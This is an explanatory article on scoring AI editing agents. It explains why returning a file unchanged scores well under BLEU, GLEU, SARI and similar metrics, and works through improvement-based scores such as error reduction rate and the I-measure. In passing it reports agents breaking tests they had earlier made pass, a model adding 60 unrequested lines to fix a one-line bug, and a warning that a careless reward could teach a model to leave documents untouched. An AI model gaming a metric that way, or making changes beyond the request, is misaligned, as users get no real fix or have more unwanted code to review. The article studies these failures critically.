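# Evaluating AI Editing Agents When Doing Nothing Scores Well

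## Why leaving a file untouched can earn a high score

An editing agent is an AI system that changes an artifact a person has already made, such as a program, a document, a configuration file or a database record. Someone requests a bug fix or a reordered table, for example, and the agent returns a new version. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex edit whole software projects, while GitHub Copilot suggests changes near the programmer's cursor. Developers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

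Most of a file is usually already correct when the agent starts. An agent that returns it untouched can therefore score well, and on at least one benchmark it would beat every model that tried to do the task.

### How editing differs from writing from scratch

An editing system starts with an existing version, and its result depends on that version, whereas a system that writes from scratch starts with only a request. Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2020) drew this contrast in *Text Editing by Command*, for which they collected nearly 12 million single-sentence edits from Wikipedia's revision history. In a sample of about 119,000 of these edits, the median sentence had 23 words and the median edit inserted or deleted three. In *Excision Score*, Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) define revision as altering a relatively small portion of a text or program while keeping its core meaning.

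The part of a file that needs no change has value, and an agent can damage it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on real open-source projects. Each request started from the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests checked the code every time. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while handling a later request. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate and Kimi K3 the highest. The broken test usually covered code that the agent itself had added earlier, rather than the developers' original code.

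*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built from real files in 52 professional fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles. In each task, a model first made a change, such as splitting a ledger into one file per expense category, and then was told to reverse it. A perfect editor would end with the original document. After ten of these round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost about 25% of the content on average. About 80% of the loss came from a few rounds that each lost at least 10 points. The models did much better on Python code, which 17 of the 19 restored intact.

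### The null action and the null baseline

Scoring an edit involves three versions of the artifact. The source is the version before editing, the output is the agent's version, and the reference is the version the evaluator accepts as correct.

The null action is to return the artifact exactly as it was received. The null baseline is the score an evaluation gives for taking the null action on every task. Felice and Briscoe (2015) call it a "do-nothing" baseline in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, and Faltings's team calls theirs a parrot.

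Null baselines vary widely between benchmarks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that people might delegate to an agent with tools, tested an agent that sent one fixed, uninformative reply and touched nothing, and it succeeded on 0 of 397 tasks. DELEGATE-52 measures how closely the final document matches the original, so an agent that ignored both halves of every task would get a perfect score. The best real model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.9%.

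A single benchmark can have two very different null baselines. On the chains that Cuadron and Gupta built, an agent that never edited would complete no requests, because the new tests for each request fail on the old code, but it would get a perfect score for not breaking tests.

### Four outcomes for each part of an artifact

To see where these scores come from, it helps to compare the three versions part by part. A part may be a word, a line of code or a formatting attribute, depending on what the evaluator counts. Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues (2012), in *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems*, set out the comparison for grammar checkers, and it carries over to other kinds of editing. Each part has one of four outcomes, given here with their standard statistical names:

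- Needed edit made (true positive, TP): the source was wrong, and the output matches the reference.
- Needed edit missed (false negative, FN): the source was wrong, and the output still matches the source.
- Needless edit made (false positive, FP): the source was right, and the output differs from it.
- Correct part left alone (true negative, TN): all three versions agree.

An agent may also find the right place but make the wrong change, so that all three versions differ. Chodorow's team count this as a success if the task is only to find errors. If the task is to correct them, they count it as two mistakes by the agent, a needless edit and a missed one.

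The null action produces only missed edits and correct parts left alone. How well it scores therefore depends on how much a metric pays for the correct parts. Accuracy, the share of all parts that end up right, pays for them in full:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Chodorow and colleagues give the example of a collection of learners' essays in which 13% of the prepositions were wrong. A checker that always answered "no error" would be 87% accurate on those prepositions. Accuracy can be even higher when every word is scored. In the essays that Felice and Briscoe used, about 95% of the words needed no correction, so making no changes was about 95% accurate.

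### Precision, recall and F-beta

Precision is the share of the agent's edits that are right. Recall is the share of needed edits that the agent made. F-beta combines the two in a single number:

Precision (P) = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall (R) = TP / (TP + FN)

F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

None of these formulas includes TN, so a large amount of correct text cannot inflate the scores. Leaving TN out also means the evaluator does not have to count the places in a text that could have contained an error but didn't, a number that is often unclear.

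Beta sets how much weight precision gets relative to recall. At 1 they weigh the same, and below 1 precision weighs more. In *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014) lowered their competition's beta from 1 to 0.5. They reasoned that users accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are highly accurate, and that a missed correction does less harm than a wrong one. In their worked example, a sentence needs three edits and the system makes one of them, correctly. Precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F0.5 is 0.71. Suppose a bolder system makes three edits where the sentence needed one, and gets that one right. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1. F1 is 0.50 for both systems, but F0.5 is only 0.38 for the second.

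Felice and Briscoe use an invented example to show how the measures score doing nothing. Four of a text's ten parts need an edit, and the other six are already right.

| Agent | Needed edits made (TP) | Needed edits missed (FN) | Needless edits made (FP) | Correct parts left alone (TN) | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
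| System 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| System 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| System 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| System 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

System 1 makes five edits and four are right, so its precision is 4/5. It makes all four needed edits, so its recall is 4/4. Its F0.5 is (1.25 × 0.8 × 1) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.83. Nine of the ten parts end up right, so its accuracy is 0.90.

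The null action makes no edits, so its precision is zero divided by zero, which scorers set to a perfect 1 by convention. Its recall is 0 out of 4, so its F0.5 is zero. Its accuracy is 0.60 because 60% of the parts were already correct.

System 4 corrects all four errors but spoils all six correct parts, so the text ends up with six errors and accuracy falls to 0.40. Its F0.5 is still well above that of the null action and slightly above that of System 3, which did no net harm. An agent whose only edit spoiled a correct part would get an F0.5 of zero, the same as the null action, which does no damage. The null action's accuracy, however, comes entirely from parts that were already correct.

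### Undeserved and deserved credit

Doing nothing earns undeserved credit when a task needs an edit but the metric rewards text that didn't need to change. Faltings's team scored their parrot, a baseline that returns its input unchanged, with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. It scored 0.67 out of 1, but zero when they compared only the inserted or deleted words. Evaluators can fix this problem by changing the metric.

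An evaluator who has to keep the metric can at least check whether agents exploit it. Laban and colleagues knew that a model could earn a perfect score on DELEGATE-52 by returning its input, so they had GPT 5.4 judge only whether the model had attempted the instruction in each of 12,409 editing steps. Models had attempted all or part of it in 93.8% of steps. In 3.0%, they had returned the input unchanged, returned nothing or produced unrelated text. The low scores therefore reflect real mistakes. In 16.7% of steps, however, the model did only part of the edit, which is probably easier to reverse, so these steps may have raised the scores a little. Laban and colleagues also warn developers who might train models on such tasks that a carelessly designed reward could teach a model to leave the document alone.

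Other tasks need no change. The bug in a report may already be fixed, a case that *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) examines, or a customer may ask for something that the rules forbid. Leaving the artifact alone is then correct and deserves full marks. But an agent that read the code, tried to reproduce the bug and found it gone produces the same untouched file as an agent that never opened it, so both get the same score. This is how an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). A stricter metric would not help, because the outcome is correct. The evaluator needs other evidence of judgement, most simply from similar tasks on which doing nothing is wrong.

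*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) lists "no edit" as one of the model's possible responses. GitHub's MustHave test cases check that the model makes suggestions a programmer should get, and its MustAvoid cases check that the model withholds unwanted ones. A model that never suggested anything would presumably do very well on MustAvoid, but it would earn nothing on MustHave. Such a model would be easy to spot because the two scores are kept separate.

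### Under-editing and over-editing

An evaluation can push agents to under-edit or over-edit. Under-editing means leaving out changes that the task requires, and the null action is its extreme case. Over-editing means changing more of the artifact than the task requires.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) describe a case of over-editing in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They planted a bug that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and data conversions that nobody had asked for. Both the one-line fix and the long one passed all five tests, so a score based on those tests would be the same for both. A person reviewing the long fix would notice the difference, but would have far more code to read. The extra lines could also break behaviour that the tests do not cover.

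Scoring choices that look harmless can favour agents that edit too little or agents that edit too much. *WordInferBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit Microsoft Word documents, scores only the attributes that differ between the source and the reference, so an agent that leaves the file untouched scores zero. But this measures only recall, and neither of the benchmark's two metrics counts damage to attributes that should have stayed the same. A measure that rewards small edits has the reverse weakness, because making no edit gets the best score. Zhu, Lim and Kan therefore compare edit sizes only among repairs that pass the tests, so that a weak model gets no credit for returning the broken code unchanged.

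Pressure to act can both help and harm in the same experiment. Cuadron and Gupta also ran a version in which the agent learned that its work had failed verification and had one chance to repair it. The share of chains that agents completed rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but the share in which they broke a passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a broken feature is compared with a missing one, which the completion rate alone doesn't measure.

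An evaluator has to decide how much credit an agent should get for leaving a file untouched, and how to read every other score against that credit. The editing model that Faltings's team trained reached a BLEU score of 0.70, only slightly above the 0.67 scored by the parrot, a baseline that returns the text unchanged. On the words that changed, the model had an F1 of 0.41 and the parrot had zero.

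## Why similarity to a reference rewards an unchanged copy

The parrot baseline that Faltings and colleagues tested scored 0.67 on BLEU because BLEU measures how much of the output's wording also appears in the reference. In most editing tasks the source already shares most of its wording with the reference, so an unchanged copy scores well. Kishore Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translation, where the problem hardly arises because an untranslated sentence shares few words with its translation.

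### How BLEU works

BLEU compares short runs of words, called n-grams: single words, pairs, triples and quadruples. For each length n, the scorer works out what share of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference:

p_n = output n-grams that match the reference / all n-grams in the output

An n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a correct word earns nothing extra. The scorer then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

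BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. For shorter outputs it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Some papers report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1 and others on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a 20-word sentence needs one word in the middle replaced, and the agent returns the sentence unchanged. Nineteen of the 20 words match. The sentence has 19 pairs of neighbouring words, and the wrong word spoils two of them, which leaves 17. It also spoils three of the 18 triples and four of the 17 quadruples. The length is right, so BP is 1:

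BLEU = (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

The agent that fixed nothing gets 0.86. A second agent that corrects the wrong word but also swaps one other word for a synonym has just as many mismatches and gets the same score. If it swaps two other words, some distance apart, its score drops to 0.71, well below that of the agent that did nothing.

An unchanged copy scores higher as the text gets longer. With one wrong word in 40 it scores 0.93, and with one in 200 it scores 0.99. On a long file that needs a small edit, doing nothing scores almost as high as a perfect result.

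### What copies scored on published benchmarks

Iso, Qiao and Li (2020), in *Fact-based Text Editing*, gave systems a draft and a list of facts, and asked them to add the missing facts and delete the unsupported ones. On their WebEdit dataset, returning the draft unchanged scored 66.67 BLEU. A text-to-text model trained on pairs of drafts and revisions, but not given the facts, scored lower, at 63.61, even though 6% of its outputs matched the reference exactly.

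The same thing happened on WikiIns, a set of Wikipedia sentences with editing instructions (Chen, Li and Wan, 2023). The median sentence has 29 words, and the median edit changes one. When an edit replaces one word in the middle of such a sentence, the formula gives an unchanged copy 0.91, close to the measured score of 89.85 out of 100 for copying. Three trained systems scored lower, between 80.62 and 83.00, even though they got 18% to 30% of the sentences exactly right.

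Part of that gap may be justified, because Chen and colleagues suspect that two of the three systems inserted irrelevant words in the wrong places, which is worse than leaving a sentence uncorrected. The advantage of copying is clearer in the results for T5, a language model trained on a random sample of unfiltered Wikipedia edits. It got 17.4% of the sentences exactly right, but its BLEU of 89.41 was still slightly below the copy's.

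For code, the best-known example is the repair task in *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of programming benchmarks. Systems must fix buggy Java functions. On functions of up to 50 tokens, an unchanged copy of the input scored 78.06 and beat all three trained models. On functions of 51 to 100 tokens, it scored 90.91, and only CodeBERT did better, with 91.07. The copy repaired none of the functions. On the collection's Java-to-C# translation task, an unchanged copy scored only 18.54, against 79.92 for CodeBERT.

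An unchanged copy does not always beat trained models. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) covers a task in which a model revises code to satisfy a reviewer's comment. The unchanged copy scored 58.75, while the weakest trained model in the results table scored 77.03. The copy's score is still useful because it shows that the scale effectively starts near 59.

The table compares the unchanged copy with one trained system on each dataset. BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference, and the copy scored zero on every dataset. The teams calculated BLEU in slightly different ways, so only scores in the same row can be safely compared.

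| Dataset | Copy's BLEU | Trained system | System's BLEU | System's exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebEdit (Iso and colleagues) | 66.67 | Text-to-text model | 63.61 | 6.2% |
| Wikipedia edits (Faltings and colleagues) | 67 | Interactive Editor | 70 | 30% |
| WikiIns (Chen and colleagues) | 89.85 | Transformer | 83.00 | 29.9% |
| *CodeXGLUE*, shorter functions | 78.06 | CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% |
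| *CodeXGLUE*, longer functions | 90.91 | CodeBERT | 91.07 | 5.2% |
| Code review (CodeReviewer's test set) | 58.75 | T5 | 77.03 | 15.1% |

### Metrics that look at the edit

The simplest solution is to rank systems by exact match, as *CodeXGLUE* does. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) also makes it the main metric, because an unchanged copy can score best on BLEU and on CodeBLEU, a variant that accounts for a program's syntax and meaning. The paper's other reason is that only the exact fix is sure to compile. This claim is too strong, since programmers can often fix a bug in several ways, and exact match rejects all but one of them.

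Exact match also gives no credit for a partly correct edit, which makes it nearly useless on long texts. Iso and colleagues' best system matched the reference on 24.8% of the texts in WebEdit, which average about 22 words. On their second dataset, RotoEdit, where texts average about 200 words, it matched 2.65%. *Model-Agnostic Syntactical Information for Pre-Trained Programming Language Models* (2023) reports both BLEU and exact match because either can mislead on its own.

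**Word-edit F1.** Faltings and colleagues compared lists of edits instead of whole sentences. Each edit consists of an operation (insert or delete), a position and a word, so replacing a word takes two edits. Let E_out be the set of edits that turn the source into the output, and E_ref the set that turns it into the reference:

P = |E_out ∩ E_ref| / |E_out|

R = |E_out ∩ E_ref| / |E_ref|

F1, the F-beta score with beta set to 1, is zero for a copy because a copy has no edits to match. It also separates easy edits from hard ones, which BLEU did not. The trained model's BLEU was higher than the untouched source's by 0.03 on grammar and style edits and by 0.04 on content edits, which suggests similar success on both. Its word-edit F1 was 0.46 on grammar and style edits and 0.20 on content edits.

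Recall alone would be a poor substitute for F1. The team also tested GPT-2, an early language model, which discarded the source sentence and wrote a new one. Deleting the whole sentence includes deleting the words that needed to be removed, so GPT-2's recall was 0.38, close to the trained model's 0.41, but its precision was 0.05. Word-edit F1 is also strict about wording and position. It counts a good synonym as an error, and in the team's example the positions of inserted words refer to the new sentence, so one extra word near the start would make later insertions fail to match.

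**GLEU.** This version of BLEU, made for grammar correction, subtracts points for source wording that the reference removed but the output kept. Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2016), in *GLEU Without Tuning*, give the current formula:

p*_n = (output n-grams that match the reference − leftover n-grams) / all n-grams in the output

An n-gram is left over to the extent that the output shares it with the source more often than with the reference. The four values then go into the BLEU formula as before. In the 20-word example, the copy loses one further point for the wrong word, two for pairs, three for triples and four for quadruples:

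GLEU = (18/20 × 15/19 × 12/18 × 9/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71

The first version of GLEU penalized source wording that appeared in none of the references, with an adjustable weight on the penalty. Adding references shrank the penalty, because more of the source's wording appeared in at least one of them, so evaluators had to retune the weight. The revised version picks one reference at random for each sentence and averages the scores from 500 runs. Among the entries in the 2014 grammar-correction contest, the first version ranked the unedited essays fifth out of 13, and the revised version ranked them eleventh.

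**SARI.** Wei Xu and colleagues introduced SARI in 2016 for text simplification. It gives equal weight to the words that a system keeps, adds and deletes:

SARI = (F_keep + F_add + F_delete) / 3

In the variant that Iso and colleagues used, each part is an F1 score, averaged over n-grams of one to four words:

- F_keep compares the source n-grams that the output keeps with those that the reference keeps.
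- F_add compares the new n-grams in the output with the new n-grams in the reference.
- F_delete compares the source n-grams missing from the output with those missing from the reference.

In the 20-word example, the copy keeps everything it should, so its recall on keeping is perfect. It also keeps the wrong word, which lowers its precision to the same four fractions as in BLEU. F_keep is 0.92 and the scores for adding and deleting are zero, so SARI, the average of the three, is 0.31.

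**UpdateROUGE.** ROUGE is another measure of shared n-grams, common in summarisation. *FRUIT* (2021), a benchmark for updating Wikipedia articles with new information, introduced a version that ignores every sentence the update did not touch. Take U_out as the sentences in the output that are not in the source, and U_ref as the sentences in the reference that are not in the source. For single words:

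P = words shared by U_out and U_ref / words in U_out

R = words shared by U_out and U_ref / words in U_ref

UpdateROUGE-1 is the F1 score for this precision and recall. An unchanged copy contains no new sentences, so it scores zero. *FRUIT* also counts names in the new text that appear in neither the article nor the evidence, to catch invented facts. An agent that writes nothing gets a perfect count of zero, so the count is useful only alongside a measure of the update itself.

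### The repairs on one sentence

The next table applies the formulas to five possible results for the same 20-word sentence. The changed words are far enough apart that no n-gram contains two of them. A perfect correction would score 1.00 on every measure, and exact match would be zero in all five rows.

| What the agent did | BLEU | GLEU | SARI | Word-edit F1 | UpdateROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
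| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replaced the wrong word with another wrong word | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Fixed the error and changed one correct word | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Fixed the error and changed two correct words | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Missed the error and changed one correct word | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Under GLEU, an unchanged copy can still match or beat the output of an agent that fixes the error. The agent ties with the copy after two needless changes, compared with one under BLEU. GLEU also gives a score of 0.86 to an agent that replaces the error with a different one, which is no better for the reader than leaving the original error.

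Word-edit F1, like F0.5, gives a score of zero both to doing nothing and to the purely harmful edit in the last row. A system trained on word-edit F1 would therefore lose nothing by guessing whenever it would otherwise leave a sentence unchanged.

UpdateROUGE goes further and rewards the damage. Once an agent changes any word in a sentence, the whole sentence counts as updated, and the words it left alone earn credit again. The agent in the last row therefore scores 0.90 for making the sentence worse. On longer texts, UpdateROUGE also fails to penalize an agent for deleting a sentence that should have stayed, because that sentence is in neither U_out nor U_ref.

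Of the five measures, SARI separates these cases best. It scores the copy far below the partial fixes and slightly above the harmful edit. But the copy still gets 0.31, nearly all of it for keeping words that nobody asked the agent to change.

### Keeping text can be worth something

That credit for kept words is large on RotoEdit, which Iso and colleagues made from summaries of basketball games. Leaving the drafts alone scored 95.72 for keeping, 0.05 for adding and 23.01 for deleting:

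SARI = (95.72 + 0.05 + 23.01) / 3 = 39.59

A table-to-text system, which ignored the draft and wrote a new summary from the facts, had component scores of 39.12, 14.78 and 16.00, which average to a SARI of 23.30. The unchanged copy had a SARI of 39.59, and about 32 of those points came from keeping words. Its deletion score was 23.01 even though it deleted nothing, probably because many tasks only called for insertions and the scorer gave full marks for deleting no words when none had to be deleted.

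Without the keep part, SARI would reverse the order and score the table-to-text system (15.39) above doing nothing (11.53). That ranking would be worse, because most of what the drafts said was true and the table-to-text summaries lost much of it. Iso's team also ran a tool that extracts facts from each text and checks them against the reference. The untouched drafts had an F1 of 76.51 on facts, compared with 32.33 for the table-to-text summaries.

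On the same fact check, the untouched drafts scored higher than every system in the study. FactEditor, the team's own model, had a SARI of 74.72, almost double that of the untouched drafts, but its F1 on facts was only 63.39. The extraction tool makes mistakes, so the exact gap in F1 is uncertain. Still, FactEditor would seem to have greatly improved the summaries if judged only by SARI, and to have damaged them if judged only by the fact scores.

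On WebEdit, by contrast, the table-to-text system scored higher than the untouched drafts on factual accuracy (90.40 to 80.21) and SARI (43.83 to 31.51). But the untouched drafts scored much higher on BLEU (66.67 to 33.75).

Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues (2024), in *EDITEVAL*, ran a copy next to eight language models, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT, on ten editing datasets. Three of these come from IteraTeR, a collection of human revisions to Wikipedia, news and scientific text. On all three the copy had the highest GLEU:

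| Type of revision | Copy's GLEU | Best model's GLEU | Copy's SARI | Best model's SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 86.0 | 85.2 | 32.3 | 52.1 |
| Clarity | 62.9 | 58.4 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Coherence | 77.2 | 70.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |

On the clarity revisions, the unchanged copy ranked first by GLEU and last by SARI. A sentence can be made clearer in many ways, and a model that revises it differently from the human editor changes words that the reference kept. GLEU was a better measure on JFLEG, a set of ungrammatical sentences with four corrected versions each, where the copy scored 40.5 and InstructGPT scored 59.3.

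SARI had failures too. In the WAFER-INSERT task, the model has to restore a sentence missing from a Wikipedia passage, using source documents. The unchanged copy had a SARI of 33.6, higher than six of the eight models. Some of those low scores were deserved, since three of the six models scored between 1.3 and 5.1, which is possible only if they failed to keep most of the passage.

On the *FRUIT* task, UpdateROUGE, which ignores that kind of loss, gave the model T0++ a score of 3.7 and an unchanged copy of the article a score of zero. T0++ had a SARI of 12.6, compared with 29.8 for the copy. Since SARI is an average of three parts, T0++ cannot have scored more than 37.8 out of 100 for keeping text, so it must have lost or rewritten much of the article.

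### What recent papers report

Whole-text similarity is still in use. *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of more than 30,000 edits to Wikipedia articles, LaTeX documents, code and database files. It scores models with BLEU and a version of ROUGE, both computed on the full text. Its best model, FineEdit-Pro, had a BLEU of 0.92, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had 0.83, but the results include no score for an unchanged copy.

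A score of 0.92 is hard to interpret without knowing what an unchanged copy would score. One of the requests was to add an asterisk to a LaTeX heading. The LaTeX samples run to several subsections, so a copy would score close to 1 on a task like that. The low scores are also hard to interpret. When asked to add a column to a database table, Gemini returned a command for adding a column instead of the edited file. Such a response shares little text with the reference, whether or not the command would work.

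Zeng and colleagues used the changed lines to clean their data, but not to score the models. When an automatic judge was given only the changed lines, 94% of the examples it selected were correct, compared with 85% when it was given the full edited text.

Code review researchers have similar habits. In *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) surveyed 24 studies published between 2015 and April 2024. They counted 48 combinations of task and metric, 22 of which appeared in only one paper, and found that 15 studies compared their models only with other black-box models. They recommend a no-change baseline. At least one of the 24 studies, the CodeReviewer paper, had one, although the survey reports that none did. *Exploring the Potential of Llama Models in Automated Code Refinement* (2024), a later replication with Meta's Llama models, keeps BLEU and exact match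 and adds trimmed versions of both, which remove the explanations chat models write around their code. Trimming makes the comparison fairer to chat models, but it would not lower the score of an unchanged copy.

Of the 2026 benchmarks, WordInferBench scores only what should change, much as UpdateROUGE does. DELEGATE-52 still compares whole documents, though Laban's team took into account that an unchanged copy gets a perfect score. Most teams could report the copy's score with almost no extra work by running their existing scorer on the source files.

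## Scoring an edit by its improvement on the original

An evaluator who knows what an unchanged copy scores can build that number into the metric. An improvement score measures how much of the gap between the null baseline and a perfect result the agent closed:

Improvement = (system score − null baseline) / (maximum score − null baseline)

Suppose a document scores 95 out of 100 before anyone edits it. An agent that raises it to 96 closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, so its edit scores (96 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 0.2. An agent that leaves the document alone scores 0, one that perfects it scores 1, and one that lowers it to 94 scores −0.2. If the document had started at 50, the same one-point gain would have scored only 0.02.

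Rescaling changes how some of the earlier BLEU scores compare. CodeBERT scored 91.07 on the longer functions in *CodeXGLUE*, and T5 scored 77.03 on code review. Unchanged copies scored 90.91 and 58.75 on those tasks, so the improvement scores are 0.02 for CodeBERT and 0.44 for T5. The Transformer tested on WikiIns gets −0.67, even though it corrected 30% of the sentences exactly. Rescaling sets the score of an unchanged copy to zero, but if the metric undervalues good edits, the improvement score will too.

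### Error reduction rate

Researchers in text normalisation, which turns informal social media posts into standard spelling, already report their results this way. van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *MultiLexNorm*, ran a competition on 12 languages and language pairs. Their main metric was the error reduction rate (ERR), which applies the improvement formula to word accuracy:

ERR = (accuracy − share of words that needed no change) / (100% − share of words that needed no change)

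The null baseline here is the share of words that were already right. The organisers included a "leave-as-is" system in the results, and its ERR is zero by definition. They wanted to compare datasets that needed very different amounts of editing. Only 7% of the English words needed a change, compared with 37% of the Turkish ones. A system with 93% accuracy would have an ERR of 81% on the Turkish data but about −1% on the English data, slightly worse than doing nothing.

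Written in terms of edits, the formula is:

ERR = (words fixed − correct words spoiled) / words that needed fixing

Replacing one misspelling with another does not lower the score, because the word was already wrong. The best system in the competition, ÚFAL, had an average ERR of 67%.

In *MultiLexNorm++*, Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added five Asian languages. They retrained ÚFAL and also tested four older language models, including GPT-4o, each combined with an error detector and a dictionary. All five systems left the Korean text with more errors than it started with. ÚFAL had an ERR of −2.4%, and the language models ranged from −6.9% to −14.8%. A simple baseline that gives each word its most common replacement in the training data had an ERR of 6.4%. But ÚFAL had the highest F1, 25.4 against 15.7 for the baseline, so a developer choosing by F1 would have picked ÚFAL over a baseline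 that reduced errors.

### The I-measure

F-beta gives zero both to the null action and to an agent that makes only wrong changes. Felice and Briscoe designed the I-measure (I for improvement) to distinguish the two. Felice (2016), in *Artificial error generation for translation-based grammatical error correction*, adds that any system looks better than doing nothing when its F-score is compared with the null action's zero. The I-measure has three steps.

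The scorer first lines up the source, the output and the reference word by word, leaving a gap where one version lacks a word that another has. It picks the alignment with the lowest total penalty, summed over the three pairs of versions. The penalty is 0 for identical words, 2 for a word opposite a gap, and 3 for two different words.

Chollampatt and Ng (2018), in *A Reassessment of Reference-Based Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, give an example. The source is "Thus, advice from hospital plays the important role for this." The reference inserts "the" before "hospital", changes "the important role" to "an important role", and changes "for this" to "in this". The system only changes "the" to "an". The alignment has 13 positions, counting punctuation and the gap before "hospital". The system makes one needed edit, misses two, and leaves ten correct positions alone.

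Next, the scorer calculates a weighted accuracy (WAcc), in which the agent's changes count more than the words it left alone:

WAcc = (w × TP + TN) / (w × TP + TN + w × FP + FN)

Felice and Briscoe set the weight w to 2. Under plain accuracy, an agent that fixes one word and spoils another ties with the null action, but they thought a user would prefer the original text. If the agent replaces an error with a different error, the scorer counts half a needless edit and half a missed one. This lowers the score more than leaving the error alone, which is not true under ERR. The weight doesn't affect the null action's score because the null action makes no edits.

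In the hospital example, the output's weighted accuracy is (2 + 10) / (2 + 10 + 2) = 0.857, and the source's is 10/13 = 0.769.

Finally, the scorer compares the two values, using one formula for gains and another for losses:

If the output is better than the source: I = (WAcc of output − WAcc of source) / (1 − WAcc of source)

If the output is worse than the source: I = (WAcc of output / WAcc of source) − 1

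The formula for gains is the general improvement score, which gives the hospital sentence 0.38. Scores run from −1, for a text with everything wrong, to 1, for a perfect text. If the two values are equal, the score is 0, unless the source was already perfect. In that case the general formula would divide zero by zero, but the I-measure gives a score of 1 for leaving the text alone.

The table uses the same invented ten-part text, in which four parts need an edit, and adds an agent whose only edit makes a correct part wrong.

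| Agent | Fixed | Missed | Spoiled | F0.5 | Improvement score (plain accuracy) | I-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| System 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| System 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| System 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| System 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| One harmful edit | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

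Both improvement scores put the harmful edit below the null action, and System 4 well below zero.

### Re-ranking the CoNLL-2014 systems

CoNLL-2014, for which Ng and colleagues lowered beta to 0.5, was a competition in correcting essays by learners of English. Felice and Briscoe rescored the 12 teams that had published their systems' output. They combined corrections from the two official annotators with alternatives that three of the teams had proposed, so that a system could match one annotator on one error and another annotator on the next. They could automatically determine which corrections were compatible in only 711 of the 1,312 test sentences, so they left out the rest.

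Only one of the 12 systems, UFC, scored higher than the unchanged essays. The table shows five of the systems. The F0.5 scores use the original annotations, and the other columns come from the I-measure's word-level comparison.

| System | F0.5 | Precision | Recall | Errors fixed | Correct words spoiled | I-measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFC | 13.8 | 73% | 3% | 19 | 5 | +1.35 |
| Null action | 0.0 | 100% by convention | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
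| CUUI | 44.1 | 46% | 34% | 290 | 303 | −2.18 |
| AMU | 40.5 | 40% | 28% | 219 | 281 | −2.47 |
| CAMB | 39.7 | 38% | 43% | 386 | 563 | −5.15 |
| NTHU | 32.3 | 27% | 25% | 196 | 467 | −5.29 |

UFC changed only 26 words in a text of about 13,750. CAMB, which came third by F0.5, fixed 20 times as many errors but spoiled even more correct words. The systems' rankings by F0.5 and by the I-measure had a correlation of −0.53, so a system that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other.

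The double weight on changes explains part of this. CUUI, which ranked first by F0.5, had a plain accuracy of 93.82%, just below the source's 93.91%. Doubling the weight lowered its score to 91.86%, which is clearly worse than the source. But UFC is also the only system that fixed more words than it spoiled, so the main result doesn't depend on the weight.

The ranking may still be unfair to the other systems. Their developers probably tuned them for F0.5, the competition's metric, and a good rewording that no annotator thought of counts as damage. Human judges later put CAMB near the top.

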